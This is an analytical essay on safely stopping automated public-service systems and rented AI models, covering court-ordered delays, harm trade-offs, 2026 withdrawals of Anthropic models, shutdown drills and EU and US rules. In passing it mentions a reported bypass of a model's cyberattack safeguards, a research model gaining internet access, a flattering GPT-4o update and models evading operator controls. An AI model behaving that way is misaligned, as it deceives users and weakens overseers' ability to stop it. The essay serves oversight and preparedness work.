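The judge, Chamberlain (2024), wrote in *ECPAT UK v Kent County Council* that the Home Office had closed the last of the hotels on 31 January 2024, six months after the ruling. The three-week delay contributed to this, but Chamberlain also held several further hearings, required both sides to submit evidence of what they had done, and ordered the Home Office to take all possible steps to move each new child out of a hotel within five working days.

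The council had said at times that it could not safely take in more children. It was looking after 466 on the day of the ruling and 777 less than seven weeks later. The increase does not prove all 777 were safe, but Chamberlain concluded that the court should not assume the council was right whenever it said it was full. A deployer asking for more time has a similar reason to overestimate *b*, so someone else should check its estimate.

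German legislatures have a mixed record with the deadlines their constitutional court sets. At the end of 2014 the court gave parliament until 30 June 2016 to reform inheritance tax. Parliament missed the deadline and finished the reform later that year, after the court had announced that it would return to the matter. In another case, the court twice asked without success for higher allowances for civil servants with three or more children. The third time, it set a final deadline and fixed an amount that the civil servants could claim if parliament missed that deadline. Parliament then acted in time, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

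A replacement can also repeat the original fault. In 2008 the same court objected to an effect of the federal election law that could cost a party seats for winning more votes. Haug (2012), in *Das Bundesverfassungsgericht als Gesetzgeber anstelle des Gesetzgebers*, reports that parliament changed the law, but that four years after its first ruling the court found the effect still present to a considerable extent.

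These few prominent cases cannot show how often public bodies waste a delay, but they suggest that a deadline works better if something happens automatically when it passes. The housing office's approval software, for example, could switch off after 12 weeks unless an outside reviewer agrees to an extension. The risk is that applicants will suffer for the office's failure if its officers are not ready by then. A safer version would have the office pay every new applicant provisionally from that date, so that the office bears the cost instead.

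Stopping at once does not guarantee fast preparation either. The Dutch tax authority needed five years or more to replace parts of its fraud register after switching it off. An office that expects Ts to be eight weeks should consider what would happen if it were a hundred weeks.

### Harm to different people

The formula adds up harm as if one person suffered all of it. If the housing office keeps its approval software running, some households will wrongly be refused money so that many more do not have to wait. The refused households gain nothing from this, and nobody has asked them whether they accept it.

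A wrongful refusal may also do a worse kind of harm than a delay. A household waiting for a decision can tell its landlord that the money may come, but one that has been refused may lose its home. If the office counts a week under a wrongful refusal as more than about ten times as bad as a week of waiting, the example gives the opposite answer and the office should stop the approvals at once. No measurement can settle whether ten is the right number. The office should at least publish the weight it uses, because an unweighted total treats the two kinds of week as equally bad.

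Withdrawing only some of the system's functions can avoid part of this conflict. The software could keep approving applications while officers decide every case it would have refused. Most applicants would then get their money as quickly as before. This works only if the cases sent to officers are few enough for the available staff to handle.

If the office cannot avoid harming some people to benefit others, it can at least compensate those it harms. It should keep a list of everyone it refuses during the delay, which will also make later corrections much faster.

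### Whether unlawful decisions can be weighed at all

Some lawyers would reject the whole calculation because an agency has no right to make an unlawful decision, however useful a delay might be. The UK Supreme Court took a position close to this in *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (2010). After the court found that orders freezing the assets of terrorism suspects were void, the Treasury asked it to suspend the ruling, arguing that banks would then be unlikely to release the money. The majority refused because the orders had never had any legal effect and a suspension would give the false impression that they still bound people. Lord Phillips, the court's president, objected to a procedure "designed to obfuscate the effect of its judgment". Lord Hope, the deputy president, would have granted the suspension, according to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2010).

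Under the 2022 power to suspend a quashing order, the law treats the unlawful act as valid for all purposes until the quashing takes effect. JUSTICE's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill* (2021), a law reform organisation's briefing on the bill as it then stood, warned that someone charged under an unlawful regulation could lose a defence and that others could lose claims for compensation. With a suspended order, these losses should be temporary, because the act becomes void from the beginning once the suspension ends.

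JUSTICE objected more strongly to another remedy in the bill, prospective-only orders, which cancel an act for the future but leave its past effects in place. People who had already suffered from the act would get no remedy, and governments would have less reason to obey the law. Such an order against an unlawful debt calculation could stop new debts but leave people without refunds for old ones.

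It is also unclear how to enforce a delay. *Remedial Discretion in Judicial Review* (2024), a comment on the Kent case, notes that the Act does not directly specify what follows if a public body breaks the conditions. The quashing might take effect immediately or on the original date, or the breach might count as contempt of court. The comment also criticises courts for often leaving the terms of their orders unpublished.

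The objection to weighing is convincing for penalties, because an agency that stops an unlawful penalty breaks no other duty to the person concerned. It is less helpful for payments, because an agency that stops approving applications may fail people who are legally entitled to help, as Arkansas did when it lost the algorithm that set care hours. The agency is then at fault whether it stops or continues, so it cannot use a rule against unlawful conduct to decide which to do.

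Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced this problem in 2010, when it found that parliament had calculated basic unemployment benefits by an unconstitutional method. Striking the rules down immediately would have left officials with no legal basis for paying anybody. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010* (2010) therefore kept the rules in force and gave parliament until the end of the year to replace them. If parliament was late, the new rules would still have to apply from 1 January 2011.

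But the court ordered the government to immediately cover certain recurring special needs that the benefits left out, because it could not accept that violation "even on a temporary basis". It was willing to tolerate a faulty calculation for some months, since the standard amounts were not evidently too low, but not to leave anyone below the minimum for a decent existence. A benefits agency could likewise keep an imperfect formula running while immediately paying anyone the formula leaves without enough to live on.

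All these powers to delay belong to courts, so an agency that knows its decisions are unlawful can't give itself more time. If it believes that an immediate stop would hurt people, it should ask a court for a delay and submit its estimates of the harm, so that the other side can challenge them.

### The best case for each side

Delay is easiest to defend when a payment function makes few serious errors and has no fallback, and a court sets the end date and checks progress. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, suggests that the power to delay might also lead courts to enforce procedural duties more firmly, because they can give a public body a second chance to comply. When quashing an act would cause chaos, English courts could already declare it unlawful and leave the public body to correct it. A suspended quashing order that takes effect in three weeks puts more pressure on the body than a declaration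 with no deadline.

The opposing case, for stopping at once, rests partly on the purpose of a quashing order. The civil liberties group Liberty (2022) argued that once a court has decided to quash an unlawful decision, it is right that the decision should "stand no longer". A practical argument is that the agency asking for time usually supplies the estimates of how long it needs and how much a stop would hurt, and it suffers little if both are wrong. Stopping at once puts the burden of the missing fallback on the agency and ends the harm to people who never agreed to wait. This case is strongest for penalties, which the agency can stop imposing without taking help from anybody.

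Stopping a payment system at once is harder to defend, because the lack of a fallback would hurt applicants, who have no more control over the agency than the people its software wrongly refuses.

### Who should bear the risk while the facts are uncertain

An agency often has to choose between stopping at once and stopping in stages before it knows whether its system is unlawful. A British case about protest law shows how a delay can place the risk of unlawfulness on the public. In May 2024 the High Court found that the government had no power to lower the threshold for police to restrict protests from "serious" disruption to anything "more than minor". The High Court's *Liberty v Home Office Press summary* (2024) records that the court gave permission to appeal and suspended its order until the appeal was decided.

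The police needed no fallback, because they could have returned to the old threshold. The suspension protected the government in case the High Court was wrong, but it meant protesters could still be arrested under regulations the court had ruled unlawful. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on 2 May 2025, and the government gave up the case the following month, according to Liberty (2025). Liberty, which had brought the case, called for an urgent review of all arrests and convictions under the regulations. It had earlier counted hundreds of arrests since the regulations began, though it is unclear how many took place during the suspension.

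The housing office can include uncertainty in its calculation. Suppose its lawyers need a few weeks to find out whether the cancellations are wrongful. If they are, each week of running does 50 household-weeks of harm, and if not, it does none. Stopping the cancellations during the review does 10 household-weeks of harm a week through fraud. The office should stop them if:

probability that they are wrongful × 50 > 10

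A probability above 20 per cent that the cancellations are unlawful is enough to justify stopping them, so the office should not wait until its lawyers think they are probably unlawful. For approvals, the same comparison favours running the software during the review even if the lawyers are certain it is faulty, because running it causes 20 household-weeks of harm a week and switching it off causes 300.

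Stopping the cancellations can still be justified below 20 per cent, because the office can bear a loss more easily than a household. It can spread a month of wrongly paid rent over its whole budget and may recover some of the money later, while a family that loses its home may never get it back. The office also chose the software and holds the records that could show whether it works. This reasoning has limits, since taxpayers fund the losses and identity fraud also has victims, but for cancelled payments the public body should normally carry the risk.

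How long the system has been running also matters. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Sanctions imposed on recipients of unemployment benefits to enforce their cooperation obligations* (2019) requires more compelling evidence for benefit cuts the longer they have been in force. The court allowed parliament to rely on plausible assumptions for cuts of 30 per cent, but not for cuts of 60 per cent or the complete loss of benefits. Without waiting for new legislation, it immediately limited cuts for repeated failures to cooperate to 30 per cent and required exceptions for extreme hardship, while the smaller cuts continued.

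## Withdrawing general-purpose AI models

An agency that runs its own software can choose when to stop it, or can ask a court for more time. It has less control if the service runs on a general-purpose AI model, a program that can read letters, write code and do many other tasks. Few public bodies could build such a model, so most rent one from a supplier such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The model usually runs on computers outside the agency, and the agency sends it requests over the internet.

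### What changes when the model is rented

If the imagined housing office rents its model, several other parties can end the service. The supplier can retire the model or close the office's account. A government can order the supplier to stop providing the model or forbid the office to use it. A network failure can also cut the connection. In each case, the office may get no warning.

Withdrawing a general-purpose model may affect many organisations at once. When Arkansas lost its algorithm for setting care hours, other states carried on as before. If 200 housing offices lose the same model in one evening, they will all look for temporary staff and a replacement model at the same time, and the replacement's supplier may not have enough computers to serve them. An office's plan to borrow officers from the next town works only if that town does not rely on the same model.

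A replacement model can be equally accurate and still decide differently. If two models each get 5 per cent of yes-or-no decisions wrong, but on different cases, they will disagree on 10 per cent of cases. If an office with 20,000 households swaps one model for the other, 1,000 households will go from a right decision to a wrong one and another 1,000 from wrong to right. The office's error rate will not change. The office can find these cases in advance by running both models on the same past applications.

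Stopping an AI agent can also leave a task half finished, because an agent carries out a series of steps using other software. An agent that handles a family's move might close the old claim, open a new one and redirect the rent. If access ends after the first step, the family has no claim, and officers may not know how far the agent got. The office can reduce these risks by having the agent open the new claim before it closes the old one, and by recording every step where officers can still read it when the model is off.

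### Anthropic disables Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Presumably, it had no quick way to check its customers' nationality.

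The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that keep Fable from helping with cyberattacks. The company had reviewed a demonstration that revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on this evidence.

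The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The week before, the government had let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so many customers had a fallback. Gartner, a consultancy, still advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to those models, and to choose a substitute for each task based on how risky the task is. This is sensible because a model that writes acceptable marketing copy may be too unreliable to check a medical form. It is unclear how many services failed during the 18 days.

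### The US government removes Claude

A slower withdrawal of all Anthropic's models had begun in February. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and it was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

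On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The Pentagon later limited this ban to the contractors' defence work.

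#### Civilian agencies

The civilian agencies moved fastest. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI platform for the government, suspended all Anthropic models the same day. The personnel agency blocked Claude, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The nuclear security agency told its teams to pause work that used Claude.

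The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". In a safe withdrawal, an agency does this work before announcing that it will disable the system. But the court record does not describe any member of the public losing a service, which may mean that civilian agencies did not yet depend much on Claude.

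#### The Pentagon's wind-down

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. She alone could grant exemptions, and only for critical national security work with no viable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Units requesting an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes an expert who saw the exemptions as recognition of how hard it is for vendors to certify that they have removed a company from their whole supply chain.

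The exemption rule made practical sense, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude was dangerous. The units most likely to qualify were those that depended on Claude most, for the most sensitive work. If Claude could have sabotaged military systems, those units most needed to stop using it.

The deadline moved from 27 August to 2 September, and then to 29 September after Davies issued a second memo on 2 April. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that the Air Force did not issue its own one-page order until 21 May. Its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, asking them to find every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. That letter came 98 days into the 180-day period, although some contractors had received earlier notice. Finding every use is difficult because one company's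 software often contains another's, and the final user may not know that the software includes Claude.

#### What users said

In March 2026, Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that they did not want to give up Claude (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, Air Force Times). One official said staff were already doing some of its work by hand in Excel, such as searching large datasets. Developers would lose agents they had built to sift through information, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its intelligence and targeting software for the military. The head of one contractor said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff were deliberately delaying the switch, and a technology chief at another federal agency planned to do the same in the hope of a settlement.

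By September the Pentagon was describing the change as a success. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

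Both accounts come from people with a stake in the outcome, since the staff who spoke in March were losing a tool they liked and Michael was defending a policy. Faster progress than the contractor predicted suggests that replacing the model was easier than it looked, or that the Pentagon shortened its certification. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how quickly or accurately analysts worked before, during and after the change. Several rival suppliers also wanted the Pentagon's business, an advantage that a small council would lack.

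#### Where matters stand

Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Spanish, confirmed in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The withdrawal is still disputed in court.

The government had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, and courts have ruled in opposite directions. The district court in California suspended the orders on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to overturn the designation under the other law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States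 Department of War*.

The California court also found that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a Claude model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. If a model on a classified network turned out to be dangerous, only the military or its contractors could switch it off. With Fable, by contrast, the supplier could end access in an evening and customers couldn't prevent it.

### Many hospitals lose one intermediary

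The loss of a shared supplier can do far more damage than either withdrawal of Claude appears to have done. Change Healthcare, a US company, passes insurance claims and payments between hospitals, doctors, pharmacies and insurers, and handles about 15 billion transactions a year. On 21 February 2024 attackers encrypted Change Healthcare's systems, and its owner, UnitedHealth Group, disconnected it to keep the attack from spreading.

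Disconnecting Change Healthcare was probably right, but hospitals across the country could no longer send claims in the usual way. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals in March 2024, 94 per cent reported financial harm and 74 per cent reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. A third said the attack had disrupted more than half their revenue. About 60 per cent expected to need two weeks to three months to return to normal once Change Healthcare was fully working again.

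Small practices had less money in reserve. An informal survey by the American Medical Association in March and April received more than 1,400 responses. Of the respondents, 80 per cent reported losing revenue from unpaid claims and 55 per cent reported using personal funds to cover expenses. These shares may be too high, because both associations were asking for financial help for their members and practices in trouble had more reason to answer.

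The hospitals still had their doctors, beds and medicines, but they had lost their connection to the insurers. To switch to a competitor, they had to sign a contract and set up new links while many others were trying to do the same. A service that only sends text to a rented model should find it easier to switch, since it keeps its own records and needs fewer links. But a service whose supplier also stores its case files and runs agents in its payment system would have much the same difficulty as the hospitals.

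### OpenAI's pause and the 35-second halt

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause caused no comparable trouble. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

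A developer that halts its own training delays its next model, which mostly harms the developer itself. It can usually save the half-trained model and continue later, and the public keeps using the models already on sale. The default outcome is therefore good for nearly everyone outside the company, as it was for households when the housing office stopped cancelling payments.

Halting a model that handles emergency calls is different, because callers need an answer in the next minute. OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds measures how fast the output stops. It doesn't include the time before staff or another model takes over the work, which the deployer also needs to know. A fast stop could even be more harmful if it halts thousands of agents in the middle of a task.

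### Does dependence make a dangerous model harder to stop?

A model may have to be stopped within hours if, for example, criminals learn to use it to attack hospitals, or if it starts to evade its operators' controls. The argument for shutdown readiness is that dependence on a model makes stopping it so disruptive that decision-makers hesitate while the danger continues. A service should therefore prepare to lose a model before coming to depend on it. Collingridge and Weizenbaum raised the same concern about older technologies.

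As with the housing office's cancellations, a careful decision-maker stops the model if the probability that it is dangerous is above *C* ÷ *H*, where *C* is the daily harm from stopping it and *H* is the daily harm it does if it is dangerous. The argument therefore does not require anyone to be cowardly or greedy.

Suppose *H* is 1,000 and, with few users, *C* is 10. Stopping the model is then justified if the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 per cent. After five years of growing use, *C* is 200 and the threshold is 20 per cent. If officials now think there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, they will leave it running, which is the right decision by their own figures. If a fallback cuts *C* to 50, the threshold falls to 5 per cent and they should stop the model. *C* also grows during a long stop if staff have lost the skill to do the work themselves.

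In practice the threshold for stopping a model may be even higher, because the supplier loses revenue from the first hour and officials are blamed for any queue, while the harm from leaving the model on may fall on other people. But an outside authority that loses little from a stop may order one too readily, which is Anthropic's complaint about the June directive.

The Fable case fits the view that a fallback makes stopping easier. The government shut down the widely used model in one evening, which appears to contradict the argument. But users could switch to Anthropic's other models, which kept *C* low, and the person who signed the order did not have to deal with the customers.

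The Pentagon seems a clearer example of hesitation. It called Claude an unacceptable risk but kept using the model for months, including in the war with Iran. The California judge, however, found that officials did not actually fear sabotage. They had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after the designation, and according to news reports in April, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was already using Mythos. If the judge was right, the long phase-out shows only how much time the Pentagon wanted in order to change suppliers conveniently. The appeals court took the security concern more seriously.

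The evidence that stopping a system is disruptive is therefore strong. The claim that this disruption will delay an urgent AI shutdown is plausible but has not been cleanly tested. It would still be unwise to put off preparing until it has been, because the test would be a real emergency. The amount of preparation should depend on *C*. An office that uses a model to tidy up its newsletters needs almost none, but one that uses it to approve rent payments should be able to keep approving them if the model is withdrawn on any day.

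### Correcting a model after release

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), written by O'Brien, Ee and Williams for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out what developers could do about a dangerous model that is already in use. Its proposals draw on how companies respond to cyberattacks. A developer could block certain users, limit how often people can use the model, remove some of its abilities or forbid particular uses. If these measures weren't enough, the developer could shut the model down.

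Their paper recommends that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams with plans for such emergencies, and agree with customers in advance that these corrections are allowed. The last recommendation matters to a public body because it would learn from the contract how much notice to expect. The paper excludes models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take back the copies. A model can also be out of its developer's reach without ever having been available for the public to download, as Claude was on the Pentagon's systems.

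In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began rolling the update back three days later and took about 24 hours to finish, to avoid causing new faults. This case was simple because the previous version was still available and there was no dispute over whether to act. OpenAI's halt system is much faster, but the company described it as a control on its own jobs.

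OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a given use. It reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. Reviewers could also consider what would happen to customers if the model had to be withdrawn the next day. OpenAI can answer only part of that question, because it does not know which households would miss their rent as a result.

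### Objections

An older model is a good first fallback for most services, provided that the office has tested it on real cases and the supplier has promised to keep it available. Many of Fable's users fell back on an older model in this way. This works when the fault is confined to the newest model. It would not have helped the US agencies, which had to give up everything Anthropic made. It may also fail if the older model was trained similarly and has the same flaw, or if the service relies on something only the new model can do.

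Another objection is that a complete stop is rarely necessary, because the supplier can block the dangerous uses and leave the rest. Fable returned on roughly these terms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new classifier, a program that checks requests for signs of misuse, which also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocking some uses is usually better than blocking all of them, for the same reason that the housing office should stop only its cancellations. But someone has to build the means to do this beforehand. In June, Anthropic received an order that covered only some of its users, but it had to shut out everyone. Filters that look for suspicious requests are also a weak protection against a model that misbehaves on ordinary ones.

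The third objection is harder to answer. An office that has a tested fallback may feel safe enough to hand more of its work to AI, and the total harm could rise. Suppose a stop does 300 units of harm in each unprepared service and 100 in each prepared one. If readiness leads four times as many services to adopt the model, a single stop will do a third more harm than before:

4 × 100 = 400, compared with 1 × 300 = 300

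Drivers may go faster because they trust their brakes, and deployers may similarly rely more on an AI model if they have a fallback. Whether they do depends on whether the lack of a fallback makes them cautious now. The Pentagon put a single supplier's model on its classified networks without an alternative ready, so such caution seems unlikely to be common. The risk would also be smaller if deployers gave the model no more cases than the fallback could handle.

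## What readiness for shutdown requires

Shutdown readiness is the tested ability to stop a system within a set time while keeping harm to users within a set limit. A deployer has to choose a time and a limit for each thing its system does, because otherwise nobody can check whether the deployer is ready. The imagined housing office might decide that it must be able to halt automated payment cancellations within an hour. It might allow a day to halt automated approvals, and promise that no applicant will wait more than a week for a decision if the stop lasts up to four weeks.

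### Switches, defaults and connections

Programmers have to build a separate switch for each function beforehand. Anthropic had no switch for foreign users in June 2026, so it had to shut out every customer. The housing office can test its switch on a copy of the system by turning off cancellations and confirming that approvals still go through.

The office should also write down the default outcome of each function and check it against real cases. A daily list of ended payments would reveal an incomplete stop like Australia's. If a default is harmful, the office may be able to change it before an emergency, for example with a standing rule that a benefit continues when the renewal software has not run.

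A map of connections records what each function receives, what it passes on and what else it relies on. A diagram of data flows would not have shown the gap in Michigan's fraud screening, because the screening relied on a delay. Testing one change at a time would not have revealed the gap either, because thieves could get ahead of the screening only after the agency both ended the 10-day hold and allowed more backdating.

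Testers should remove controls two at a time. Michigan weakened seven controls, which make 21 pairs, and staff could have tested each pair with an invented claim that the screening should catch. This would have found the fault that mattered, though it could miss faults that appear only when three changes interact.

### Who may stop the system

The Dutch fraud register kept running for thirteen months after a warning about it, and Australia's cancellations continued for ten months after one. A deployer can shorten such delays by naming one official and setting a deadline. For example, when a lawyer doubts in writing that an adverse decision is lawful, the official could have five working days to stop such decisions or sign a reason for continuing. If the official did neither, the software would stop making them. In Australia, stopping within five days of the first warning would have prevented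 about 350 of the roughly 360 cancellations that followed it.

The same automatic stop would be dangerous for approvals and fraud screening. A sensible rule would let a duty manager stop adverse decisions at any hour without anyone else's sign-off. Stopping approvals or screening would require a ready fallback and a more senior official's signature, as Michigan now requires for its fraud software.

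### Records, permission and restart

Michigan's agency and the Dutch tax authority both had trouble reconstructing old decisions. To avoid this, the office should store the records needed for remediation in a form that staff can read when the system is off. It can test these records by picking 20 old decisions at random and asking someone without access to the running system to explain each one and list everyone else the same method affected.

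Arkansas had nurses who could have replaced its algorithm, but federal officials said the state lacked permission to use them. A deployer should therefore request approval for the fallback and the system together, and get the answer in writing. It should also complete the fallback's privacy assessment at that time. The assessment should cover how staff will use the information, which the assessment of the first Dutch replacement left out.

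A service that rents a model also needs a substitute, preferably from a second supplier, in case it has to stop using all of the first supplier's products, as US agencies did with Anthropic. The office should regularly test the substitute on past applications and reserve computing capacity for it by contract.

Restarting the software requires separate tests, as the faulty repairs in Michigan and Australia showed. Before restarting it, staff can run it on old cases with known answers, including those it previously got wrong. They can then give it a small share of new cases and check every result. Someone outside the team that repaired it should decide whether it has passed.

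### How many staff to keep

The office in the backlog example receives 8,000 applications a week, and its officers can decide 3,000 by hand. If they always take the oldest application first, the person next in line when the software returns has waited the longest. In a four-week stop, the officers decide 12,000 applications, which is everything that arrived in the first week and a half, so the next applicant has waited two and a half weeks.

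Turning this around gives the number of officers for a chosen limit:

officers = arrivals × (1 − longest wait ÷ length of stop) ÷ decisions per officer

| Longest acceptable wait | Two-week stop | Four-week stop | Twelve-week stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 80 | 120 | 147 |
| Two weeks | 0 | 80 | 134 |
| Four weeks | 0 | 0 | 107 |

The zeros are risky to rely on because an office can avoid deciding cases by hand only if the software returns before anyone has waited too long. That may be realistic for a technical fault, but stops for legal reasons last longer, about four months in Arkansas and years in the Netherlands. An office that might lose its software indefinitely needs 160 officers, enough to decide every application as it arrives.

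The formula also assumes that the officers are in practice. If lack of practice means each officer decides 40 cases a week instead of 50, the office needs 150 officers instead of 120 to keep the longest wait to a week. One way to keep them in practice is to have them decide a random tenth of all applications. That is 800 cases a week, or full-time work for 16 officers. If 120 officers took turns, each would spend one week in seven or eight deciding cases by hand. The office would also learn how often officers and software disagree on similar applications.

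### What a one-day drill would reveal

To find forgotten connections, the office has to switch the software off. Suppose it does this for one working day. About 1,600 applications arrive and the 60 officers decide 600, leaving 1,000. Once the software is back, the office can decide 200 more applications a day than arrive, so it clears the backlog in five working days. If it takes the oldest first, nobody waits longer than about five working hours, so the drill delays applicants only slightly.

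In return, the office learns how long the stop takes from the order to the last automated decision. It also learns whether officers can open the files and whether the finance department can pay a case without an automatic number. It can check the quality of the work too. If reviewers find errors in 5 per cent of the 600 decisions, the true error rate is probably between about 3 and 7 per cent.

A one-day drill would reveal much less about slow or rare events. It would miss a connection that operates only on the first of the month, when rents go out. If one application in 2,000 is of an unusual type, there is about a three in four chance that none will be among the 600. Officers who know about the drill may postpone leave and work faster than they could for a month. Applicants won't have started sending repeat enquiries, and fraudsters won't have noticed the missing checks. The drill also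 cannot test a shared supplier, because the other offices will not lose their models on the same day.

The office could cover some of this by holding later drills across a payday and without warning. A week-long drill would leave 5,000 applications undecided, and the backlog would take five weeks to clear. Before holding one, the office should arrange provisional payments for anyone who might be unable to pay rent because of the delay.

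### Evidence that drills help

Hospitals have long had to work without their electronic health records during maintenance, faults and cyberattacks. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, searched 80,381 reports of patient safety events and found 76 that explicitly involved an outage. In 35 of these, staff either had no procedure for working without the system or did not follow the one they had. In 21, they carried out the procedure successfully. Almost half of the 76 reports concerned laboratory orders and results, which pass between departments.

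These figures suggest that a written procedure is not enough and that drills should include the departments at the other end of each connection. They cannot show how much drills reduce harm, because the study did not compare hospitals that held drills with hospitals that did not. The data also leave out outages that passed safely, since staff file reports when something goes wrong.

Banks face more formal tests. In 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) asked 109 banks how they would recover from a cyberattack that had damaged the databases of their core systems, and required 28 of them to carry out a recovery test. It concluded that the banks had plans but still had work to do. This is good evidence that tests reveal weaknesses, but there is no proof that customers of the tested banks suffer less in a real failure. Banks are also practising to restore a system they trust, whereas a benefits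 office may have to manage for months without a system it cannot lawfully use.

The main reason to run drills is therefore what they uncover. This justifies a one-day drill, which costs little, but it is a weaker reason for long or frequent ones.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including some that public authorities use to decide who may receive benefits. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a law of 8 July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

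| Article | Duty | Applies to listed uses from |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Supplier must make it possible to halt the system in a safe state | 2 December 2027 |
| 20 | Supplier must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer must suspend a system that may present a risk | 2 December 2027 |
| 79 | Authority must order correction, withdrawal or recall within at most 15 working days | 2 August 2026 |

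In the Act, withdrawing a system means keeping it off the market, and recalling it includes taking it out of service.

Many existing systems have longer to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* exempts systems already in use when the duties begin unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Regulators have had the power to order a recall since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*, but there are few rules a benefits system could breach until the high-risk duties begin.

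The EU AI Act covers the stop itself well. The European Commission's *Article 14* calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and *Article 26* requires deployers to give the people overseeing a system the necessary training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. Under *Article 20*, a supplier that acts first must tell its deployers. Under *Article 82*, authorities can demand changes even to a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

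None of these articles requires the deployer to have a replacement ready. An agency whose approval software was found to discriminate would have to suspend it, and could be left, as Arkansas was in 2018, with applicants waiting and no other method ready. The European Commission's *Article 79* requires authorities to pay particular attention to systems that endanger vulnerable groups, but does not mention the people who depend on the service. Fifteen working days is also far too little time to train a benefits officer.

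The Act comes closest to providing for a fallback in the European Commission's *Article 15*, which allows suppliers to make a system robust through redundancy, such as "backup or fail-safe plans", but does not require redundancy. Recital 75, an explanatory passage that DATUREX reproduces, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for the system to interrupt its own operation safely. A system that approves payments could meet that description and still leave every applicant unpaid after it stops.

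Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. That would often be too short for remediation. Australia's department was still repaying people in December 2025 for cancellations dating back to April 2022.

The Act may also miss many systems that have caused trouble. The European Commission's *Recital 12* says the definition of AI should not cover systems based on rules defined only by people. Robodebt's income averaging was simple arithmetic, and Arkansas's algorithm sorted people by fixed criteria. The boundary is uncertain because the Commission's own guidelines on it lack an obvious logic, according to *The Commission’s guidelines on AI systems* (2025), an article on the law firm blog Data Protection Report. Someone waiting for care is affected in the same way whether the missing software learned its rules or a programmer wrote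 them.

Technical standards could settle some details, such as what counts as a safe state for a half-finished payment run. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared, and the European Parliament reported that the rest were still under development.

### American rules

US federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which OMB, the White House budget office, issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, including decisions on benefits, fraud and penalties. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, such as testing before use and an impact assessment. They must "safely discontinue" any use that does not comply.

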